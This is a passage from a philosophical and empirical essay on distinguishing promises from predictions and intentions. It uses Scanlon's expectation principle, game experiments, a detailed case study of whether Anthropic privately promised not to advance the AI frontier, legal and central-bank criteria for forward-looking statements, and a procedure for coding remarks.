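The two views differ on cases where a speaker reassures someone without promising. In *Limited Assurance*, Lewinsohn (2021) imagines Jacob, a high school senior whose father is losing sleep worrying that Jacob might enlist in a war. Jacob could promise not to enlist, but instead he lists his reasons for not wanting to. He objects to how his country is fighting, he gets shin splints, and he has fallen in love and plans to go to university with his girlfriend. His father stops worrying. Then the relationship ends, Jacob changes his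 mind about the war, and he prepares to enlist, relieved that he never promised not to.

If promising requires an intention to be bound, Jacob is free to go. But he seems to meet all six of Scanlon's conditions, so under Principle F he owes it to his father to stay. Lewinsohn thinks this is plainly wrong and that the principle is therefore too broad. A defender might reply that Jacob assured his father only that he wouldn't enlist unless his reasons changed. Lewinsohn answers that Jacob wanted his father to stop worrying, which required his father to believe that Jacob wouldn't enlist at all. The defender's reply would also weaken real promises. A promise reassures people only if they assume that the speaker will keep it, so by the same logic a person who promises to do something would be assuring others only that they will do it unless they break their promise.

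Executives often reassure people as Jacob does. Suppose a researcher with a job offer from an AI company tells its chief executive that she doesn't want to work on weapons. He says that military work would be bad for business, that half the staff would quit, and that nobody at the company has proposed it. She takes the job, and two years later the company signs a contract with an army. If a promise requires the speaker to intend to bind himself, the executive broke no promise, because he only gave her an honest account of his reasons. But if he is responsible for the expectation he deliberately created, he owed her more than an honest account.

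The views can also disagree when a speaker means to make a promise but nobody believes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Scanlon the case of a "profligate pal", a friend who has broken so many promises that no one believes the latest. Theories based on expectation have trouble explaining why he should keep it, since he creates no expectation, but theories based on intention can point out that he meant to bind himself and said so. It would likewise be odd for a company to defend breaking a promise by saying that nobody could have believed it, if the reason for the disbelief was that the company had broken its word before.

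Some philosophers who base the duty to keep a promise on the hearer's expectations require more of the hearer than Scanlon does. Judith Jarvis Thomson holds that a promise invites the hearer to plan around it, and that breaking it is wrong because of the loss the hearer then suffers. On her account, the researcher who moved across the country for the job has a complaint, but a member of the public who only felt reassured may not.

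A remark can also create a weaker duty than a promise does. According to the notes to Pomona College's *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche Spring 2023* (2023), Scanlon's Principle F requires the speaker to do what the hearer expects, while his other principles about expectations let the speaker warn the hearer instead. A chief executive who has led people to expect something, without fully assuring them of it, might therefore be free to change course but obliged to tell them in time.

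### What people treat as binding

Experiments show what ordinary listeners tend to assume, but they can't settle which theory is right, because people could be judging badly. In *Perceiving commitments*, Bonalumi, Michael and Heintz (2022) asked people for their judgments about short stories. They found that people tend to see a commitment when one person has led another to count on her and both of them know it, even if she never promised anything. This finding is close to Scanlon's principle.

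*Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) studied promises between strangers with money at stake. The first player chose between ending the game with $5 each and trusting the second player. A trusted second player could take $14 and leave the first with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gave the first player $12 five times out of six. When the players couldn't communicate, 20 of 45 second players (44 percent) chose to roll. When second players could first write a message in their own words, 28 of 42 (67 percent) did. The share of first players who chose to trust also rose, from 56 percent to 74 percent.

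In *Bare Promises* (2010), the same researchers later let second players send only a ready-made promise or a blank sheet. They reported that the scripted promise had much less effect than free messages, even though it contained the word "promise" and many of the free messages did not. This fits the idea that people respond to a person addressing them as well as to the wording. By analogy, a chief executive's own answer to a worried investor may create a firmer expectation than the sentence "we are committed to safety" on a website. The analogy is loose, since the players were strangers in a laboratory who dealt with each other once.

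In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, Vanberg (2008) had players exchange messages, then gave some of them new partners who had received promises from somebody else and did not know about the switch. The new partners expected just as much as the old ones, but players kept their own promises more reliably than they met expectations created by other people's promises. People seem to care about having given their word, apart from what the listener expects. If one person at a company gives an assurance and another decides about the release, the second may feel much less bound by it than the listener supposes.

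### Five circumstances to look for

Suppose a hospital wants to build its records system on an AI company's model, and the company's chief executive says, "We'll be running this model for years." On its own, this remark is a forecast or a plan. Five further facts would each make it more reasonable for the hospital to take it as a promise.

The hospital asked for assurance. If its director had said, "We can't rebuild our wards around something you might switch off. Can we count on it?" the executive's sentence would be an answer to her question, which would meet Scanlon's second condition. An executive who answered with a bare yes would almost certainly have known that she would take it as assurance. Asking can also count against reading the reply as a promise. If the director had asked, "Will you promise?" and the executive had replied with a list of commercial reasons, he would have offered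 less than she wanted, and she could have noticed. Lewinsohn points out that when nobody asks, we can infer little about how much assurance a speaker meant to give from the fact that he didn't promise.

The executive knew that the hospital was relying on the remark. A hospital about to sign a building contract has more to lose than one that is just curious, so a speaker who knows about the contract has more reason to be careful.

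Listeners have more reason to take a remark as a promise when the executive has repeated it. A sentence said once over lunch may be a slip, but the same sentence said at three meetings is unlikely to be. The repetition has to come from the company, though. If one hospital director tells another, who tells a third, all three may be relying on a remark the executive made only once.

Listeners have more reason to take a remark as a promise when it won something, such as a contract, an investment, a new employee or goodwill. The speaker then had a motive to be believed, and is less convincing if they later say they didn't think anyone was listening. This is weaker evidence of a promise than it looks, because an honest description of a plan also wins customers.

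Finally, the company left a misunderstanding uncorrected. Suppose the director writes, "Thank you for promising to keep the model running," and the executive reads this but doesn't correct her. His silence is evidence of what he was content for her to believe, though it can't change what he intended last week. From then on, he is also knowingly letting her rely on that belief. This is probably the most telling of the five, but only if he read the letter, since a company has no duty to correct a misunderstanding it doesn't know about.

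### What Anthropic published about the frontier

The dispute over whether Anthropic promised not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities is a good case for applying these markers, because people who agree on most of the facts still disagree about whether it made that promise. Some people who worry about AI think that each release of a better model makes competitors hurry, so they wanted Anthropic to study advanced models without setting the pace.

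Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety*, an essay on the company's strategy published in March 2023, said that the company generally doesn't publish research on making AI more capable "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress." Critics have often quoted the second half of this sentence. "Do not wish" expresses a desire, "generally" describes a practice with exceptions, and the quoted clause gives a reason for not publishing research. The sentence doesn't mention products, and a company could keep all its research secret and still release the best model in the world.

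The next few lines are better evidence for the critics. Anthropic wrote that it had trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It had now begun to release Claude because "the gap between it and the public state of the art" had shrunk. A reader could fairly conclude that Anthropic took the frontier into account when deciding what to release, and had accepted a disadvantage by doing so. But these were past decisions, and the essay says less about later ones. Anthropic aimed "to be thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities", and its approach to releasing models reflected its concern that safety research might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. Neither the aim nor the concern rules out releasing the best model on the market.

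Anthropic also wrote that it planned to make "externally legible commitments", meaning ones that outsiders could read and check, to develop models beyond a certain level of ability only if it could meet safety standards. It evidently knew how to mark something as a commitment, and it did not mark anything about the frontier that way. It also argued that excessive caution could leave safety researchers working with systems "far behind the frontier". The public text alone therefore describes an attitude and a practice but contains no promise about the frontier.

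### What people say they heard in private

The evidence for a promise comes from conversations. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, got the impression from talking to Dario Amodei that Anthropic had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch." That wording comes from *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post about a later model. Moskovitz's own message was taken down, so readers now depend on accounts from people who saw it. Those accounts convey his impression of what Amodei said rather than Amodei's words.

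The writer known as Gwern gave a fuller account in *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Gwern had talked to Amodei in late October 2022 and understood that Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for research but "would only release access to second-best models", catching up only after someone else released something better. Gwern thought the first two versions of Claude had fitted this policy. The account is first-hand, but Gwern wrote it about seventeen months after the conversation, during an argument on the subject.

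One report is valuable because it seems to predate the argument. A commenter on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a forum page about the 2023 essay, wrote that an employee had recently said "something like" this: Anthropic wanted to stay near the front so that its research was relevant, "but not at the actual front of the pack". The commenter was discussing Claude's first release as news, so the later launch could not have coloured their memory. The commenter already doubted that the company was following the strategy, since the first Claude sounded like an advance on what was publicly available.

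Other accounts came much later. In April 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quoted Ruben Bloom, who said that Anthropic employees had told him in 2022, as a reason to worry less, that the company "commits to not push the frontier". Bloom specified that they said this while justifying their own work. Mowshowitz had been under the same impression about the company. He also quoted Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. Habryka believes that Anthropic did make promises but concedes that the evidence is "largely private".

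One Anthropic employee wrote in the LessWrong discussion that, before joining, they had never had the impression that the company wouldn't advance the state of the art. They remembered the strategy as "more amorphous", something like thinking carefully about when to release models and advancing capabilities for the sake of safety research. According to a footnote in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, another employee, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, had said that Anthropic wanted to avoid "making things worse (advancing capabilities, race dynamics, etc)". That is an aspiration, but a worried listener could easily have taken it as a promise.

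The witnesses also differ about what Anthropic was supposed to have promised.

| Who reports it | What Anthropic would do | How we know | Would Claude 3 go against it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 essay | It doesn't wish to speed up progress in capabilities | Published text | It might fit badly with the wish, but there is no promise to break |
| An unnamed employee | Stay near the front, but not at it | A commenter's paraphrase, probably from 2023 | Yes, if Claude 3 took the lead |
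| Moskovitz | Not "meaningfully" advance the frontier with a launch | Other people's quotations of him | Only if the advance was large enough |
| Gwern | Train the best models, but release only second-best ones | Gwern's own account, seventeen months later | Yes, if it was the best model on sale |
| Bloom | Not push the frontier | His own account, more than three years later | Yes, if it was any advance at all |

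In *Vote on Anthropic Topics to Discuss*, a forum poll, readers could agree or disagree that Anthropic's staff had told prospective employees, collaborators and funders that they were committed not to advance the frontier with a product launch. Someone objected, "You left out the word 'meaningfully,' which is quite important." The objection is right, because a company that promised not to meaningfully advance the frontier could release a slightly better model every few months and deny each time that it had broken its promise.

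### The argument over Claude 3

When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it described the largest version, Opus, as "leading the frontier of general intelligence" and wrote of pushing "the boundaries of AI capabilities". It also hypothesised that "being at the frontier of AI development" was the best way to steer AI towards good outcomes. These remarks startled people who thought Anthropic had promised to stay back from the frontier.

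It wasn't clear that Claude 3 had advanced the frontier. According to the opening post of the LessWrong discussion, Anthropic had mostly compared it with the original GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a year earlier. A newer version, GPT-4 Turbo, scored higher than Opus on every test for which the post had results for both. Opus was probably ahead on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but nobody had published a GPT-4 Turbo result for that test. Anthropic had acknowledged in a footnote that engineers had reported higher scores for GPT-4 Turbo.

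One commenter argued that Anthropic had misled people whether or not Opus was better than its rivals. If it wasn't, the company was wrong to advertise it that way, and if it was, the company had been wrong to let people think it would hold back. This is a reasonable complaint about honesty, but it combines two different accusations. Exaggerating in an advertisement doesn't break a promise to stay behind, and might even be a sign that the company kept it.

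Critics also cited a leaked document for investors, in which Anthropic predicted that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles." One critic thought Amodei must have misled either the investors or Moskovitz. Gwern saw no contradiction, because a company can train the best model without selling it. Two leading companies could hold back improvements and release them whenever a newcomer came close, so that newcomers would give up. Others doubted that investors would provide billions of dollars on those terms. The prediction is about the industry and doesn't cover what Anthropic would release, though it does make a plan to stay second look less likely.

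Some defended the launch without discussing what Anthropic had said. In *Anthropic AI made the right call*, bhauth (2024) thought the critics were taking too narrow a view, and argued that a company with a monopoly on the best model would have a lot of power over prices. That may be a good reason to compete with OpenAI, but it would also have been a good one to tell Moskovitz that the plan had changed.

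### Was there a promise?

People who say that Anthropic made a promise point mostly to the repetition of the remarks and to what the company gained from them. Moskovitz, Gwern and Bloom describe separate conversations, at least two of them with Amodei, and Bloom's account uses the word "commits". The listeners were deciding whether to support a company whose products they feared, so they wanted reassurance. A critic suggested that Anthropic had used its safety commitments to recruit people worried about AI. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee quoted by Mowshowitz, replied that "non-frontier-pushing rhetoric" had mattered significantly more for recruitment than the company's written policy on scaling.

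This is a strong case under Scanlon's principle and a weaker one if promising requires an intention to be bound. Someone can describe a strategy many times, to people who are glad to hear it, without giving any of them the right to hold the company to it. Each version in the table would also need its own proof, because witnesses to different promises can't be counted as witnesses to the same one.

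A more moderate view is that Anthropic raised an expectation and then owed people an explanation when it changed course. The philosopher Robert Long, also quoted by Mowshowitz, compares another dispute to the belief that Anthropic wouldn't push the frontier. He says Anthropic's official position did not strictly entail this, but it was "a strong impression they gave off and benefited from." *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* similarly says that not pushing the frontier was Anthropic's general attitude around 2022 but "not a hard public commitment", so it might be reasonable for the company not to consider itself bound. The post does express disappointment that Anthropic still hadn't clarified the matter months after the argument about Claude 3.

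People who hold this view rely on the last marker, the uncorrected misunderstanding. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic should at least have known what many people believed, and that he saw no sign of anyone trying to correct it. By March 2024 the company almost certainly knew, since its own employees were taking part in the discussion. Its defenders answer that it had already corrected the misunderstanding in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, which limited the development of new models based on the safety measures in place, not on what competitors had released. But a company could follow such a policy whether it stayed behind the frontier or led it, so someone who believed that Anthropic would stay behind could read the whole policy without learning otherwise. One critic in the LessWrong discussion said this was true of their own reading.

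On a third view, Anthropic made no such promise, and people should have known better than to believe it had. The published sentence expresses a wish, the private reports are impressions, and rumours grow as people pass them on. Few companies with hundreds of employees and billions of dollars of other people's money could hold back their best product for long. Thomas thinks more generally that people who care about AI safety have too often treated Anthropic's remarks as permanent commitments, with bad results.

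The point about published text seems right, but the argument from implausibility is less convincing. Anthropic was founded in 2021, before ChatGPT had AI companies competing for enormous sums, and an unusual company might then have kept an unusual promise. Investors have accepted stranger terms, as when OpenAI advised its investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". Moskovitz had helped build one of the world's largest technology companies, so he was not naive about business. And if Amodei said something reassuring to him in order to be believed, the fact that a more cynical person would have doubted it is no defence.

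A commenter in the LessWrong discussion suggested that until about the middle of 2022, Anthropic intended to stay at the frontier without advancing it significantly, and that it changed its mind around the time ChatGPT appeared. If so, Amodei and his staff were honestly describing a plan that some listeners took as a promise. This would explain most of the evidence, including why the employee remembers nothing firmer than a strategy. Gwern's conversation took place in October, which fits this account slightly less well but doesn't rule it out.

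The available evidence best supports the moderate view. Anthropic made no public promise, but more than one person gave private assurances that helped it attract staff and goodwill. The company should have told the people who received them that its plans had changed. Amodei may well have also made Moskovitz a full promise, but an impression that others quoted from a deleted message is not enough to establish that. Later events did little to show whether anyone had made a promise, though they made it easier to judge whether one would have been broken. By 2026, Mowshowitz could write that Anthropic's models were very clearly the frontier, so if the company had made a lasting promise to stay back from it, it had broken that promise.

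Much of the missing evidence probably exists. The most useful would be a dated note or message from the conversation between Amodei and Moskovitz. People discussing that conversation didn't know whether it took place before or after Anthropic published its scaling policy. If Moskovitz asked, "Can I rely on that?" and Amodei said yes, that would be a promise under almost any theory. If Amodei was answering a question about strategy, and Moskovitz invested for other reasons, it was most likely a statement of intention. Recruiters' emails from 2022 would show whether staff used the word "commit" or listeners added it later. Internal messages from early 2024 could show whether Anthropic's leaders knew what their early supporters believed, and whether anyone proposed telling them it was no longer true.

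## How courts and central banks tell promises from forecasts

Judges and central bankers have both developed criteria for sorting what leaders say about the future. Judges have to rule on whether a statement was a promise, and central bankers see traders act on their remarks the same day. The criteria are also useful for remarks that will never be tested in court. People could argue for years about whether Anthropic had promised to stay behind the frontier because nobody had to rule on it.

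### Contract law and the justified listener

The American Law Institute's Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of US contract law that courts often cite, defines a promise as a "manifestation of intention to act or refrain from acting in a specified way" (Section 2, reprinted by Open Casebook). The speaker must make it in such a way "as to justify a promisee in understanding that a commitment has been made."

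"Manifestation" means that the speaker's outward expression counts, whatever they privately intended. Under this definition, Mr Pickwick could have promised marriage without meaning to, if his landlady was justified in understanding him that way. But the requirement to "justify" the listener's understanding also protects speakers, because a vague remark about values is not a promise even if a listener takes it as one.

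A speaker can make a promise without thinking about the law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Theories of the Common Law of Contracts* quotes section 21 of the Restatement, under which a contract can be formed without a real or apparent intention to be legally bound. Section 1 defines a contract as a promise, or set of promises, for which the law provides a remedy or which it recognises as a duty, and this definition allows for promises that are not contracts.

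The Institute's comments on section 2 distinguish promises from opinions and predictions. They also don't count words that leave the speaker free to change his mind as promises because, as with illusory promises, a listener would not be justified in expecting performance.

In *Hawkins v. McGee* (1929), New Hampshire's highest court distinguished a surgeon's predictions from his alleged promise. The surgeon wanted to graft skin onto a boy's scarred hand. When asked how long the boy would be in hospital, he said three or four days, and that the boy would be back at work a few days later. The boy's side said the surgeon also guaranteed "a hundred per cent perfect hand". The court treated the time estimate as an opinion or prediction, but held that a jury could find a promise in the guarantee.

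The word "guarantee" helped distinguish the promise from the forecast. So did evidence that the surgeon had repeatedly asked the boy's father for the chance to operate, since he had a reason to want the family to rely on him. Control over the outcome can't explain the difference, because both statements depended on how the hand healed.

### Securities law and Tesla's self-driving cars

When investors sue over an executive's remarks, the court has to decide whether the remarks misled them. It usually doesn't matter whether the executive promised anything, but judges still have to decide what kind of statement each remark is.

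A forward-looking statement is, roughly, one about a company's plans, projections or aspirations. The law firm Proskauer explains that US law gives some of these statements a "safe harbor", including those that come with meaningful warnings and those whose speaker didn't know they were false or misleading. Puffery is praise so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on it. The news site Electrek quotes a ruling on Tesla that describes it as "vague, generalized assertions of corporate optimism".

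Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín made that ruling in September 2024, when she dismissed a suit by investors who said Tesla and Elon Musk had misrepresented the company's driver-assistance systems. According to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla, Musk Get Investor Lawsuit Over Self-Driving Tech Tossed* (2024), most of the remarks fell within the safe harbor, were too general, or were not false when Tesla or Musk made them. The table draws on Electrek and a summary by the law firm Goodwin (2025). Its last column applies the categories of speech-act theory, which the judge did not use.

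| Remark | The court's treatment | Speech act |
|---|---|---|
| Projected timeline for self-driving technology | Forward-looking | Prediction |
| "Aspirationally by the end of the year" | Too vague | Aspiration, despite the date |
| "Aiming to release" | Too vague | Aspiration |
| "On track" | Too vague | Claim about present progress, with a forecast implied |
| "Absurdly safe", "superhuman" | Puffery, because nobody could objectively verify it | Boast about the product |

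"On track" is the hardest of these to place, because it describes the present as well as the future. An earlier case against Tesla concerned its 2017 statements about producing 5,000 cars a week. Davis Polk's *Ninth Circuit affirms dismissal of securities class action against Tesla* (2021) reports that aspirational claims can count as forward-looking even if they rest on assumptions about present facts. Factory staff had suggested to Musk that the production goal was unreasonable, but the court did not think this alone removed the legal protection for such statements. That seems right for a goal, since people can sincerely pursue one their colleagues consider hopeless, but it is less reassuring if investors took the statement as a forecast.

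The investors in the self-driving case appealed, and the Ninth Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, ruled against them in a memorandum it marked as not precedent. The judges read Musk's safety claims alongside Tesla's statement that the system needed a "fully attentive driver", which narrowed what the claims meant. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla, Elon Musk End Investor Autopilot Accusations on Appeal* (2025) reports that the judges concluded Musk had said only that drivers were safer with the technology than without it.

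These categories can mislead someone who uses them to look for promises. "We will publish the tests in June" is forward-looking whether the speaker is predicting, planning or promising. A court that calls a remark puffery has found it too vague for investors to rely on, but has not decided whether the speaker believed it.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk also sued OpenAI, which he co-founded, over its shift from a nonprofit to a profit-making business. In May 2026 a jury in Oakland, California, took about two hours to reject his claims because he had filed them too late. The jury's role was advisory, but OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict. According to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), the jurors did not rule on the merits of the claims, which were for breach of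 charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether the founders' statements amounted to a promise, so the verdict is not evidence either way.

### The French nuclear tests

International judges have found a promise in remarks that contained none of the usual verbs. France tested nuclear devices in the atmosphere over the South Pacific in most years from 1966, and in 1973 Australia and New Zealand each took it to the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states. France did not appear. But in 1974 its officials kept talking about their plans elsewhere:

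- On 8 June the president's office announced that after that summer's tests France would be "in a position to pass on to the stage of underground explosions".
- On 10 June the French embassy told New Zealand that the coming atmospheric tests would be the last "in the normal course of events".
- On 25 July the president told a press conference that he had "made it clear that this round of atmospheric tests would be the last".
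- On 16 August the defence minister said on television that the government had done its best to make them the last.
- On 25 September the foreign minister told the UN General Assembly that France could now test underground and had "taken steps to do so as early as next year".
- On 11 October the defence minister said twice that there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975. When someone remarked that he hadn't added "in the normal course of events", he agreed that he hadn't.

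Individually, these remarks describe an ability, a hedged forecast, a decision, an effort and a plan. Australia's attorney-general read them that way. He told the Senate that the foreign minister's statement "falls far short of a commitment or undertaking", because a country can prepare to test underground without ruling out further tests in the air.

The International Court of Justice (1974) disagreed with him and held that France had bound itself to stop. It reasoned that a state's public declaration is binding if the state intends to be bound, and that judges determine this intention from the state's words and the circumstances. The declaration can be spoken or written, and no other state needs to accept it or give anything in return.

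Several features of the remarks persuaded the judges. The president's office gave him authority to speak for France, and his ministers spoke under that authority, so the Court treated all the statements as a whole. The later ones dropped the words "in the normal course of events", and the Court concluded that any exception those words implied no longer applied. The officials were also addressing the whole world on the subject of the lawsuit, so the Court thought France had to expect that other countries might notice their statements and rely on them. The Court also found that France could not claim to have kept an arbitrary power to reconsider.

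The Court decided by nine votes to six that Australia's claim no longer had any object. In the majority's view, Australia had therefore received the assurance that its attorney-general said was missing.

The result is hard to reconcile with the Court's own rule that judges should interpret statements restrictively when they limit a state's freedom of action. "Would be the last" can easily be read as reporting a plan. The best defence of the judgment is that a head of state and his ministers repeated the point for months, to an audience they knew was worried, and dropped the hedge along the way. A sceptic could reply that finding a promise conveniently spared the Court from deciding whether the tests were lawful.

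A chamber of the same court was stricter in 1986, in a case about the border between Burkina Faso and Mali. Mali's head of state had told a news agency that his government would comply with a mediation commission's decision even if it put the border through Bamako, the capital. The judges found no binding undertaking, although "will comply" sounds firmer than anything the French president said. Mali and Burkina Faso could have signed an agreement if they had wanted one, whereas France could hardly have negotiated with its opponents without weakening its claim that the tests were lawful. If a speaker could easily have made a formal promise but gave an interview instead, that is some evidence that the remark was not a promise.

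### Forecasting an interest rate and committing to one

Central banks try to influence borrowing today by talking about where interest rates will be later, a practice known as forward guidance. *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance* (Campbell, Evans and colleagues, 2012) divides it into two kinds. In Delphic guidance, named after the Greek oracle, a bank forecasts the economy and its own likely response. In Odyssean guidance, it publicly commits to a course of action, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast.

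In January 2012 the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee said it anticipated exceptionally low rates until "late 2014". If the economy recovered early and the committee's usual approach called for raising rates in 2013, it could do so without breaking its word had it made only a forecast, but not had it made a commitment. The two readings require different conduct only if the committee comes to prefer something other than low rates. This is close to Searle's condition that a promise needs some doubt about whether the speaker would do the promised thing anyway.

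One of the paper's authors regularly attended the committee's meetings. The authors acknowledge in a footnote that readers may be tempted just to ask him what "late 2014" meant, but they worked only from what the public could know.

They first looked at how traders had reacted to the committee's earlier statements. Using the prices of contracts that depend on future interest rates, they separated surprises about the current rate from surprises about its future path. In data from 1990 to mid-2007, a statement that raised the rate expected a year ahead by one percentage point also raised yields on two-year and five-year government bonds by about 0.7 points and on long-term corporate bonds by about 0.3 points. Traders evidently took the statements seriously, but this alone doesn't show whether they heard a forecast or a commitment.

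Professional forecasters provided better evidence. If they had thought the committee was simply being tougher than usual, they should have expected higher unemployment and lower inflation. In the data from 1994 to 2007, they tended to do the opposite. After the same one-point surprise, they lowered their unemployment forecasts for the next three quarters by between 0.16 and 0.19 points, and there was weaker evidence that they raised their inflation forecast for the current quarter. The authors suggest that forecasters thought the committee had seen signs of a strong economy that the forecasters had missed, and so treated its statements at least partly as forecasts.

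The committee's statements accounted for only a few per cent of the changes in these forecasts, because much other news arrives in a month. For the period after August 2007, the estimates of forecasters' reactions were too imprecise for firm conclusions, although asset prices responded much as before. The data also stop in December 2011, a month before the committee first said "late 2014", so they can't show how people interpreted that phrase. In a follow-up, *Forward Guidance and Macroeconomic Outcomes since the Financial Crisis*, Campbell, Fisher and colleagues (2017) attribute the forecasters' puzzling reactions entirely to Delphic guidance, but leave open the possibility that the committee also successfully communicated commitments.

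From 1996 to 2007, people's expectations of interest rates a year ahead stayed very close to a simple rule based on unemployment and inflation. The 2012 paper notes that such predictable behaviour looks the same to an observer as keeping a commitment. Likewise, a company that has always tested its models before release may never have promised to.

### The promise that Australian borrowers heard

In February 2021 the Reserve Bank of Australia said that it "will not increase" its main interest rate until inflation was sustainably between 2 and 3 per cent, and that it did not expect its conditions to be met "until 2024 at the earliest." The first statement is a conditional promise, or close to one, and the second is a forecast of when the conditions would be met. People with mortgages may read such guidance differently from traders.

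The Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA) raised its interest rate in May 2022, and the public was furious. Banking Day's *RBA admits muddied rates messaging during pandemic* quotes the bank's own review, which found that many people thought it had broken "its promise". Central Banking's *RBA governor apologises over forward guidance* reports that the governor, Philip Lowe, told a Senate hearing, "I'm sorry that people listened to what we've said and acted on that".

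Judged by its wording, the bank made a bad forecast but didn't break a promise. The condition was clearly meant to keep rates low while inflation was too weak. By then inflation had risen quickly past 3 per cent, so it was no longer too weak, though a strictly literal reader could argue that the condition still wasn't met.

The borrowers' reading was understandable, though. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Review of the RBA's Approach to Forward Guidance* concedes that the bank could have done more to emphasise its conditions, and that the date came to dominate how people understood the guidance. The bank also had a separate target for the yield on government bonds, for a time those maturing in April 2024, and its governor had said that it "remains committed" to that target. Someone who heard both statements could reasonably have taken the date as more than a forecast.

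The review also describes a clearer example of a promise. In March 2020, New Zealand's central bank committed to holding its interest rate at 0.25 per cent for at least a year. Raising the rate within that year would have broken the commitment, whatever the state of the economy.

### Where the criteria agree and conflict

Courts and economists start from what the speaker said in public and infer private intentions. They look for a specific act or a checkable claim, and they give weight to hedges. They also ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the statement, but they don't simply accept the listeners' interpretation. For example, the International Court of Justice found a promise in statements that Australia had not understood as one. Many Australian borrowers thought their central bank had made a promise, although it had not stated one.

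The criteria conflict on other points. The Restatement's definition requires a promisee whom the speaker is addressing, but a state can bind itself towards the whole world. The International Court requires an intention to be bound, while American contract law does not if the listener was justified in understanding the remark as a commitment. In contract law, a precise date makes a remark look more like a promise, but in securities law and central banking it may only make a forecast easier to check.

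Suppose customers of an AI company have complained about privacy, and its chief executive tells a press conference, "This is the last model we'll train on customers' private messages. We expect to have replacement data by March."

| Criteria | "The last model we'll train on customers' private messages" | "We expect to have replacement data by March" |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement | Promise, if he was addressing the customers | Prediction |
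| International Court of Justice | Promise, since he speaks for the company, in public and without a hedge | Prediction |
| Securities law | Forward-looking, and too specific to be puffery | Forward-looking |
| Campbell and colleagues | Commitment, if the company will be tempted to go on using the messages | Forecast |

Suppose a new law will ban the practice in January. Economists who follow Campbell and colleagues would call the remark about the last model a forecast, because the company would only be describing what it was going to do anyway. A contract lawyer could still call it a promise, since people can promise to do what they are already obliged to do.

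Without such a law, the executive has most likely made a promise about the messages and a prediction about the data. If the replacement data isn't ready by March, his prediction was wrong, but the company still can't go back to using the messages.

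## Coding remarks and measuring agreement between coders

Judges deal with one disputed remark at a time, but counting how many promises an executive made in a year, or how many the company broke, means sorting hundreds of them. Social scientists call this sorting "coding" and the people who do it "coders". Readers have little reason to trust the total unless a second coder, working alone from the same written rules, would get roughly the same number.

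### A procedure for two coders

The coders first agree on which speeches, interviews and posts to include, and split them into clauses. A clause is a main verb and the words that belong to it. It includes any condition that limits it, beginning with "if", "until" or "unless", and any phrase that shows how the speaker means it, such as "I think" or "I promise you". Each clause gets its own row, which records the speaker, whom the speaker represents, the verb, the act, the date, the trigger and the audience.

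Both coders then ask the same questions in the same order:

1. Does the clause state what will happen, what the speaker wants, or what the speaker or the company is going to do? If not, label it "other". Reports about the past, boasts and recommendations to the whole industry belong here.
2. Does it name an act that the speaker or the company would perform? If not, it is a prediction when it states what will happen and an aspiration when it states what the speaker wants.
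3. Does the speaker present the act as decided? "We hope to" and "we aim to" make it an aspiration, while "we expect to" and "we'll probably" make it a prediction.
4. Did the speaker give anyone a claim on the act? The word "promise", a request for assurance just beforehand and a named beneficiary all count towards yes. If the answer is no, the clause is a statement of intention.
5. Does the promise depend on a trigger? If so, it is a conditional promise, and otherwise simply a promise.

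The question about triggers comes last because forecasts and plans can also contain an "if". For example, "If sales hold up, we'll need more chips" is still a prediction. Coders don't use dates to classify remarks, because a date doesn't turn a forecast into a promise. They record any date given in a remark for whoever later checks what the company did.

Suppose the chief executive of an AI company tells a meeting of head teachers in March: "We'll probably have the new tutor ready by May. I want every child in the country to have one. We're going to hire forty more testers this spring. If they find that it gives harmful advice, we won't release it, and you can hold me to that." The coders would get four rows, each listing the chief executive as the speaker and the head teachers as the audience.

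| Clause | Verb | Act | Date | Trigger | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tutor will probably be ready | "will probably have" | Finishing the tutor | May | None | Prediction |
| Every child should have one | "want" | None | None | None | Aspiration |
| The company will hire forty testers | "are going to hire" | Hiring | This spring | None | Statement of intention |
| The company won't release a harmful tutor | "won't release" | Holding it back | None | The testers find harmful advice | Conditional promise |

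Coders also need the label "undetermined" for clauses where they can still defend two answers after rechecking the source. If the executive had added "We'll keep parents informed," the sentence alone wouldn't show whether he was stating an intention or making a promise. The coder should write down both possibilities and what might decide between them, such as a recording of the question the executive was answering. Without this label, coders have to guess, and one who always guesses "promise" will list many more promises than one who always guesses "intention". Readers will then mistake the difference between coders for a finding about the company.

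After about a week, each coder labels the clauses again without looking at the first set of labels. The two coders compare results and discuss their differences only after this second pass. They should keep the labels they chose before the discussion and calculate agreement from those, because two people can reach full agreement through discussion even when the coding rules are very bad.

### How election researchers define a pledge

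Political scientists have been coding promises in this way for decades. In *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges*, Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2016) studied 18,743 pledges from 54 election campaigns in 12 countries. They define pledges as commitments in a party's programme to carry out certain policies or achieve certain outcomes, stated in enough detail for researchers to test whether the party fulfilled them. They recoded some older data to fit this definition, because stricter coding in one country might otherwise have made its parties look more honest.

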